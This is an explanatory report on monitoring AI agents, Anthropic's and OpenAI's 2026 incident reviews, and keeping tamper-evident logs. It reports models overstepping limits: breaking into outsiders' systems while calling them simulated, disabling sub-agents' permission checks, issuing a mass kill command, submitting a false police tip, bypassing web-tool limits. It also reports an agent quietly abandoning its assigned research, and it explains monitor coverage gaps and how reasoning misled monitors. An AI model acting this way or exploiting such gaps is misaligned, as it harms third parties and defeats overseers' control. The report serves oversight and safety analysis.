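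To test the new system, OpenAI went back to a small set of internal environments where the model had misbehaved and ran it there again with the new safeguards in place. They caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

- To open a command-line tool, the model started a second coding agent with its safety prompts turned off, which the job didn't require.
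- After a resource went missing, the model logged in to other machines belonging to the same user without a good reason. It also tried machines belonging to other employees, but failed to get in.
- When its commands kept hanging, the model issued an order that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The order timed out before it took effect.

"Low severity" seems too mild a rating for the last of these. The monitor missed the action, and the damage was small only because the command failed. A company deciding whether to rely on a monitor should grade a missed action by the damage it would have done if it had succeeded.

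OpenAI says in a footnote that replays may not reproduce the same misaligned action each time, because the model's choices are partly random and the rebuilt environments were imperfect. These replays were live restarts, and any in which the model behaved well didn't test whether the monitor could catch misbehavior. OpenAI doesn't report how many replays it ran or in how many the model misbehaved again, so "considerably more" can't be turned into a detection rate.

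A more consistent test is to feed the original transcript to the monitor one step at a time and note where it would have paused the run. The recorded actions are always the same, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model repeats its mistake. This test can't show what the model would have done after the pause, and OpenAI needed a live replay to find that out.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. The first version interrupted people too often, and the company has been tuning it since. By October it had a larger system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its layers: probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews runs, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and human responders. OpenAI now tests the system on recorded incidents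 as well as simulated attacks. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and notes that this monitoring wasn't running at the time.

### How much of the traffic monitors read

monika_j and Hobbhahn put coverage first among the claims that outside evaluators should check, ahead of whether the monitors can detect a rogue agent and whether anyone should trust them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives unusually exact figures for the company's own offline monitors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, collects them in a table, which appears here in simpler terms. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, and the other also reads what it was responding to.

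| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have a real impact, from the most common coding harnesses | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
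| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags, so about half of all text from agent harnesses reaches it. A second stage then filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest. Researchers read about 50 runs a week themselves.

For the common coding agents, this is good coverage by any standard that other companies have published. Coverage of the rest is thin. If an agent misbehaved in ten separate runs in the part of the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the monitor would have about a 2% chance of reading even one of them. These figures are for mid-July. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most capable models.

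The table does not cover some agents. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this. According to the blogger, newer blocking controls would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks.

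The report also acknowledges that an agent that understands its situation well could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, which Anthropic describes only in an unpublished version. Anthropic's models did not name these when asked to guess the most important weaknesses. Mowshowitz argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review, so that no agent could be sure its output would go unread. This would take few resources and would close the gaps caused by predictable sampling, but not those caused by missing logs.

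Anthropic has since proposed routinely publishing this kind of figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how well people oversee AI agents' actions as one of three things the public should be able to track.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Auto mode ignores what the agent writes about its intentions, while OpenAI's monitors and Anthropic's offline monitors rely heavily on it. Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary. Checking actions may catch a model that hides its reasoning but requests something that breaks a rule, while reading the chain of thought may reveal a bad plan behind actions that look harmless.

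The second half of that argument is getting weaker. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in tests of new models. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's 3 December statement, gives two examples. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

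A developer can also monitor a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. These carry information that may never appear in the model's output. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise one thing in the activations, such as an intention to deceive. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, but each one detects only what its developers trained it to detect.

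A newer method turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, V, turns an activation h into a text description. The second, R, has only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

h → V(h) = text → R(text) = ĥ

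Training rewards both models when ĥ is close to h. R can't restore important information that the description leaves out, so V learns to include it. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed them.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The researchers found that the descriptions grew more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with other methods, but live monitoring leaves no time for such checks. Lindsey argues that improving, testing and deploying monitors that read activations directly is more urgent because written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing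 techniques struggled with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, which are the conditions deployed agents work under.

Such a monitor would probably have found nothing wrong in the refund run. The agent mistook the old policy for the current one, so its activations would have contained the same error as its written reasoning. The method is meant for cases where a model's thinking differs from its writing. It also requires access to the activations. A company that rents its model receives only text, so the shop would have to rely on the provider to run the monitor and pass on the alarm.

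## What Anthropic's 2026 incident reviews showed

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Nobody had noticed at the time, so the company had to work out what happened from recorded runs. It eventually searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases. It also resampled the worst runs and fed them to its monitors to see which would have raised an alarm.

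The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, a model entered systems belonging to outsiders. The table summarises Anthropic's assessment, published on 9 September.

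| Model | Runs | Harm | What the model wrote about its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The internet is simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Copied a real company's user records and, in at least one run, changed some | The company is real but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one outside company's systems | The internet is a sealed copy; near the end, the company is real |
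| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | The machines belong to the exercise |

A live monitor would not have needed to be fast, because each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 settled on its plan at about action 67 of 1,881 and published the software at about action 1,400. If the actions were evenly spaced, at least seven hours passed between the two.

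Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had ended. If it had sampled 5%, it would have had about a 30% chance of reading at least one of the seven runs. Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had neglected evaluations, especially those built by other companies.

### Searching for runs that nobody had flagged

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review this prompted at Anthropic. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its security evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. By the end of the month it had reached two affected organisations, neither of which had detected anything itself.

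The search was quick given the number of transcripts, but it was incomplete. An AI agent did much of the searching and overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR's planned independent review of the incidents. The missing runs included a fourth incident, which involved Opus 4.6 and dated from January.

The scanner did not read the January run, so testing the scanner more carefully on the 141,006 runs would not have revealed this problem. A validation set shows only how many bad runs a scanner misses among those it reads. Anthropic found the run because it had to compile a complete set of records for an outsider.

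The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They included all the transcripts of its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to security, training runs and the logs of sub-agents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
2. Claude read those 9.2 million and looked for incidents.

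Cost is a good reason to divide the work this way. Assuming 20,000 tokens per transcript and $2 per million tokens, it would cost about $19 million to have a model read every transcript and about $370,000 to have it read only the 1.9%.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a weak test of a scanner. A scanner that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like when it set up the search. The first stage also depends on what the transcript contains. If an agent's script had contacted an outside machine without printing the address, the scan could have missed that run.

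### Changing one thing and running the model again

Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the recorded runs, with edited context, to find out why they had continued. It sampled either the next turn alone or several turns. In the longer tests, another Claude model simulated the tool results so that the restarted agent could not affect a real system. A grading model then judged whether the agent had repeated the harmful action.

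In one experiment, the researchers inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. They varied how many turns of the model's own work separated the reminder from the point where they restarted the model.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

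The reminder worked well when it was the last thing the model read, but its effect fell by more than half within three turns. The figures are all multiples of five, so each may come from 20 replays. If so, the drop from 55% to 40% could easily be chance, but the drop from 90% to 40% almost certainly isn't. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model runs.

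Since August, Anthropic has asked its testing partners to state in every prompt what is in scope. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false. Both changes seem sensible, but if a reminder's effect weakens after three turns, a sentence at the start of a run with 1,881 actions may not be enough. A harness could repeat the limits before any risky tool call. The experiment suggests that this would help, although it did not test repeated reminders over a whole run.

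The edits were especially informative for Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would respond to stronger evidence that the company was real or to evidence that the model had no permission to attack it.

| Text added to the run | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
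| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The notices about permission made a difference, but proof that the company existed did not, because the model already accepted that it existed. A reader of the original transcript could have guessed this, but only from limited evidence, because the model almost never discussed permission in its reasoning.

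In the original run, the internal research model's practice target shut down after 24 hours, which made the task impossible, and the model went looking for a replacement. In a third experiment, the researchers added an instruction saying that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns every time they restarted it from the point where it found the target gone. When they restarted it from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays.

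Opus 4.6 had a command for giving up, and used it when it detected that it had made its own target unreachable. The command failed because the harness was misconfigured, and the model tried seven more times during the run. Any monitor that looked for repeated attempts to stop could easily have flagged the run.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July explanation

The July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. It said the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation, because their prompt had stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three models it had found by then, stopped after recognising a real company.

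The evidence for the models' beliefs was mostly their chain of thought. After several experiments led it to change its mind, Anthropic wrote in September that it should not have drawn firm conclusions about those beliefs from the models' statements alone.

The researchers showed the tool results from the Mythos 5 run one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the run. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted only three of them, about 1%, as signs of a real system. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27%. Some of the gap must exist because the copies were asked whether the system was real, which made them consider the question. That can't explain the 72%, where Mythos 5 did consider the question and reached the opposite answer.

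The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero when the model published the software, even though it had received more evidence of a real internet by then. The rate also changed when the harness summarized older text from the run, rising back to about 40% after the second summary.

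In the most direct test, the researchers added signs at action 67 that the system was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took the harmful action about 45% of the time, as before. If believing it was in a simulation had allowed the model to act, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

The model's belief about whether its environment was real still had some effect. When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the software by the original route. In 22% of those replays, it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have needed certainty before it would stop, and evidence in an ordinary run is almost never that clear.

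Its answers were also inconsistent. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it reverted to complete certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise.

The internal model's good behaviour turned out to be partly luck. When the run was restarted from the point where the model had originally backed off, it backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have gone on indefinitely. The July report had mentioned only the run in which it stopped.

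Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults: the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. The researchers did not find that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. But natural language autoencoder descriptions of its activations contained a signal that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text called it simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such descriptions can contain fabricated details.

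Anthropic also searched its training transcripts for the origin of this habit. A prompted classifier found mild forms of biased reasoning in 1.7% to 3.4% of the Mythos 5 training runs it examined, depending on the stage of training. In about 0.025% of training runs, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused this by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If training had rewarded the habit, one would expect these rates to rise during training, but they did not. Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

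### How far the replays can be trusted

Anthropic states several limits of its resampling. The edits and invented tool results cannot reproduce the original environment perfectly, and that alone may change the model's behavior. The replays also start in the middle of a run. A model that has already taken a thousand actions in an attack may continue partly because the earlier text contains an attack, and the replay can't show whether the model would have started one. Models graded most of the outputs, so nobody checked all the verdicts by hand. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between two versions of an experiment than in any single percentage.

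By that standard, the result of the scope reminder is fairly solid, since the same grader judged every version. The 5.5% is less certain.

Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is surprising, since both methods depend on the model knowing its reasons and reporting them honestly, and the July report went wrong because it relied on the model's account. The answers also changed with the wording of the question.

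Testing newer models on old recordings adds another difficulty, because the new model continues from actions it never chose. At the decisive point in each recording, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time in the Mythos 5 run but proceeded almost every time in the internal model's run. Testing it on only one of the recordings would have led to a confident but wrong conclusion about Opus 5.

Anthropic also built new simulated exercises and ran the models from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that some or all of its surroundings were fake. This time it was correct, so the runs can't show what the same model would do on the real internet. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three figures.

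In UK AISI's security tests, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was deliberately enabled in these tests. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project, although AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has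 written that nothing is real. That seems right, since a model that attacks whenever it convinces itself it is in a simulation could do so on the real internet too. Their work also independently supports Anthropic's September explanation, though the evidence comes from a separate incident.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic tested its monitors on the recorded runs from the three incidents it had found in July, so it did not have to repeat any of the attacks.

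After the incidents, Anthropic built new blocking monitors to catch models that probe or escape a test environment, and they caught the behaviour reliably. This was to be expected because the developers already knew about these cases when they designed the monitors, so an escape that looks different would be a harder test.

Anthropic also tried monitors it had built for other purposes. The classifiers that stop people from using its public models for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents, usually within the first 7,000 tokens. But they reacted to the instructions, which openly describe an attack exercise, so they would also have blocked the legitimate part of the test. Evaluators turn them off for that reason.

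The results for auto mode, Claude Code's blocking monitor, and for one of Anthropic's offline monitors were more mixed.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that auto mode would have denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the chain of thought | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor, without the chain of thought | About 50% of actions flagged | No figure | Incident probably missed |

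Denying 66% of actions would probably have been enough to stop Mythos 5, because auto mode doesn't let an agent continue on its own after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, Mythos 5 would reach that limit after about seven actions on average, and Opus 4.7 after about eleven. The internal model, with 7% of its actions denied, would usually reach the other limit first, twenty denials in a session, after about 290 actions. Its break-in took about 250, which suggests that auto mode might have stopped it too late. These figures are rough because real denials come in clusters.

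In a few replays that started from the point of a denial, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, and the internal model rarely continued. Anthropic thinks auto mode did badly on the internal model's run because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

The offline monitor failed on the worst incident because it accepted the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which would have made its actions permissible. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. The evidence of an attack was already in those records. Mythos 5 need not have been trying to deceive anyone, since a model that mistakenly concludes it is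 in a simulation would write the same reasoning as one trying to mislead a monitor.

The internal model's run shows that monitors sometimes need the chain of thought, which auto mode ignores. The exercise required breaking into machines, and the transcript contained little sign that these particular machines belonged to someone else. The offline monitor flagged the run because the model eventually wrote about the harm. It did not flag the user's messages, tool calls or tool results, so it would probably have missed the incident without the model's own words.

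Auto mode and the offline monitor therefore failed on different runs. A company could run the offline monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms. How many more is unclear because the 50% comes from a harmful run. Without the model's explanation, the monitor might also flag many harmless security exercises. Anthropic has added another offline classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these and plans to make its existing monitor harder to mislead.

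### Smaller incidents on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a set of less serious cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts into four kinds. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. These cases are consistent with the result of the 481-million search, which had ruled out only further incidents about as serious as the first four.

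The form submission that drew the most attention was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on the site and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was not forwarded to the police.

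The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. A spam filter had already prevented the harm, without help from any monitor at Anthropic. Even if an offline monitor had taken a week to find the form, the company could have warned the police in July. The harness could have prevented the submission by refusing to send forms to any site that wasn't on an approved list.

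Anthropic chose a broader remedy and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This makes the tests less realistic, but it doesn't depend on a monitor recognising a harmful form. The company is also changing its training, because in most of the October cases a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The same tendency had appeared in the July incidents.

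### METR's review

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

METR has since published two other pieces of work on Anthropic, neither of which is that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the August report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions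 and disclose that the redactions existed.

If Anthropic made similar redactions to the incident review, readers would have METR's judgement but few of the transcripts behind it. However, Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so other researchers can run their own monitors on it, with and without the chain of thought, and check whether they get the same result.

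## Privacy, tampering and legal duties in keeping traces

Anthropic could restart its models from the middle of their attacks because it had kept the full text of those runs. The shop needs the same kind of record to replay the run that led to the wrong refund, but that record also holds the customer's name, address, complaint and order history. It may also hold the key the agent uses to log in to the payment service. Most of these details have nothing to do with the old policy, but the shop can't know in advance which ones an investigation will need.

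Redpanda's *Transcripts and AI Observability* describes a commercial product that records every agent run, including the full conversation and the arguments of each tool call. The company warns that these records may contain sensitive information and advises customers to restrict access and review the data before sharing it.

### Four ways to protect the content

| Method | Replaying the refund later | What the shop gives up |
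|---|---|---|
| Redaction at recording | Works, with placeholders for the customer's details | Any removed detail that turns out to matter |
| Encryption with few key holders | Exact, once someone unlocks the record | Quick access, and the whole record if the key is lost |
| Text stored apart from the trace | Exact, as long as both stores keep their part | A single place to look |
| Deletion after 30 days | Exact until day 30, then impossible | All older runs |

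Redaction protects customers best, because a thief can't steal text that the shop never stored. Chronicle, the replay tool by Chawla and Koul, removes secrets before it writes anything and keeps the structure that its tests check. Deciding what counts as a secret is difficult. In one of Chronicle's test incidents, an agent based a refund amount on the order's identifier. If the software had replaced the identifier with a placeholder, an engineer could not have seen where the amount came from. In the shop's case, a rule that removes dates would delete the date at the top of the old policy, which is the best clue in the trace.

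Placeholders can also interfere with the replay. SymTrace compares each call with the recorded one, so it would stop if the harness requested the real order number and the record contained "ORDER-1". The shop would have to use the same placeholder everywhere, including in the starting data.

Encryption avoids these problems but slows access. An investigator may have to wait for approval, which is acceptable a week after the refund. A live monitor has to read the text immediately, so it needs either its own key or a copy of the text from before encryption. Either way, the text could also leak from the monitor.

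Separate storage, which OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data, lets engineers study timing and errors without seeing customers' messages. But if the text expires before the trace, the link at step 3 no longer works and the trace shows only an ordinary file read.

Short retention does more harm the longer faults go unnoticed. The shop's employee spotted the old policy after a week, so the shop could still have replayed that refund under a 30-day limit. But if agents had been using the policy for 90 days, the shop could identify only about a third of the affected customers from its traces. Anthropic found its January incident in August, long after a 30-day limit would have erased the transcript.

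Some attacks are also visible only across many requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary on the report itself, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the account holders' own systems, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing requests over time. The blogger considers this a standard security argument for keeping data but expects some heavily regulated customers to leave.

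A combination seems best for the shop. The shop could redact passwords and keys during recording, since a replay can use dummy ones, and encrypt the remaining text in a separate store. It could base the retention period on how long it took to discover past faults.

### Making changes visible

An agent that can run commands might be able to delete its own log, by accident or on purpose. The first protection is to send each entry to an *append-only* log on another machine, where the agent can add entries but can't change or remove old ones.

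Administrators usually have more power than the agent. According to Redpanda's documentation, deleting the "topic", the stream that holds the traces, permanently deletes all of them, and the software then creates an empty topic in its place. This is possible even though Redpanda calls the record permanent and write-once, and several machines keep matching copies. Customers can't change the retention period.

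A *hash chain* doesn't stop anyone from changing a log, but it makes changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Each entry's hash depends on its own content m and on the previous entry's hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

A toy function simple enough to work by hand is

h(i) = (31 × h(i−1) + m(i)) mod 997

where "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. Suppose the chain starts from 100 and the shop logs three events from the refund run, with one number standing for the content of each.

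| Entry | Content | m | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read version 3 of the policy | 3 | (31 × 100 + 3) mod 997 = 112 |
| 2 | Sent a refund of $80 | 80 | (31 × 112 + 80) mod 997 = 561 |
| 3 | Sent 1 email | 1 | (31 × 561 + 1) mod 997 = 443 |

If someone now changes the refund in the log from $80 to $60, anyone who recomputes the second hash gets 541, which doesn't match the stored 561. If the forger replaces 561 with 541, the third hash should be 820, which doesn't match the stored 443, so the forger has to rewrite every later hash too.

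A person who controls the whole log can rewrite the chain of hashes, so the shop should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside, such as its auditor. An auditor who holds 443, the hash of the third entry, can detect a rewritten chain that ends in 820. The auditor can also detect that someone deleted the third entry, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the first two entries still form a valid chain that ends in 561. This does not protect entries added since the shop last sent a hash.

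The toy function is too weak for real use. A refund of $1,077 also gives 561, so a forger could substitute it without changing any hash. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed so that nobody can find a matching substitute in practice.

With a good hash function and an outside copy, the chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the auditor received the hash. It can't prove that the shop recorded everything or that the entries are true. If the instrumentation had skipped the refund, the log would go straight from the policy to the email, with hashes of 112 and 482, and the chain would still be valid. If the payment tool had reported $80 but paid $800, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. To catch either problem, the shop has to compare its log with an independent record, such as the payment company's statement.

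Hash chains also conflict with deletion, because removing one customer's entry breaks the chain. One solution is to encrypt each run with its own key and compute the hashes from the encrypted text. To delete a run, the shop destroys its key. The text becomes unreadable, but the chain can still be checked. The shop's lawyers would have to confirm that this counts as deletion. Hashing the unencrypted text would be less private, since someone could try every likely refund amount until one matched the stored hash.

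### A setting that turned off the safeguard and its log

Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. It first deployed models with this safeguard in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing the company's August Risk Report, says that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

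The cause was one setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging of flagged traffic, so Anthropic's reviewers received no alarms from these platforms.

Anthropic still had the conversations themselves, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything people had written during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although Sonnet 5 may have missed some high-risk transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted the text after 30 days, the review could have covered only about one month of the eleven.

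An empty log looks the same whether the traffic is harmless or the logging is off. Someone could have told the difference here, because the red-teaming alone should have produced many entries. An alarm for a sudden drop in flags would not have helped, since there had been no flags from the first day. Nobody was looking closely either, and Anthropic's February Risk Report had not considered these platforms a source of risk. The company has since raised the report's rating from "very low" to "low", and believes the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

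*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same document, suggests three precautions:

- Keep logging independent of the switch that controls the safeguard.
- Have a separate service write a receipt for each request before it goes through, then check that the receipts and the log match.
- Regularly send a request that should raise an alarm, and treat silence as a failure.

The third is probably the easiest to add. The contractors produced roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, so a daily test could have exposed the gap after about one day's exchanges instead of after 133 million. The test would have to go through the contractors' platform with the same settings, because a test sent through Anthropic's public service might have correctly raised an alarm and so given false reassurance about the contractors.

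A similar test might have caught another failure, in Anthropic's filters for keeping certain transcripts out of its training data. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a misconfiguration stopped the filters from working for several generations of models, and nobody noticed.

A working record can also go unread. The blog post describes an experiment in which several Claude agents looked for training data that would make a model misaligned. One agent wrote in their shared notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and others followed. The automated scores still looked normal. People learned of the refusal three days later, when someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

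Anthropic now plans to collect the logs of all its critical AI development in one place and have AI analyse them. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Central collection makes the logs easier to search, but Anthropic will still need something like the receipts to find agents that never send logs.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields where stand-alone systems can count as high-risk. Systems built into products covered by EU safety law can also count. These rules would probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to the refund agent.

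Article 12 concerns how the system works. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. The article leaves the exact contents open for most systems. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd:

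- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

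A deployer therefore can't rely on a model company's 30-day copy and has to arrange its own storage. It must also monitor how the system operates and assign competent people to oversee it. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also exempts most systems already in use before those dates unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August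 2030. The Commission may limit the logging duties for regulated products where other EU law protects people equally well. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep data needed to check compliance, which could override a short retention period.

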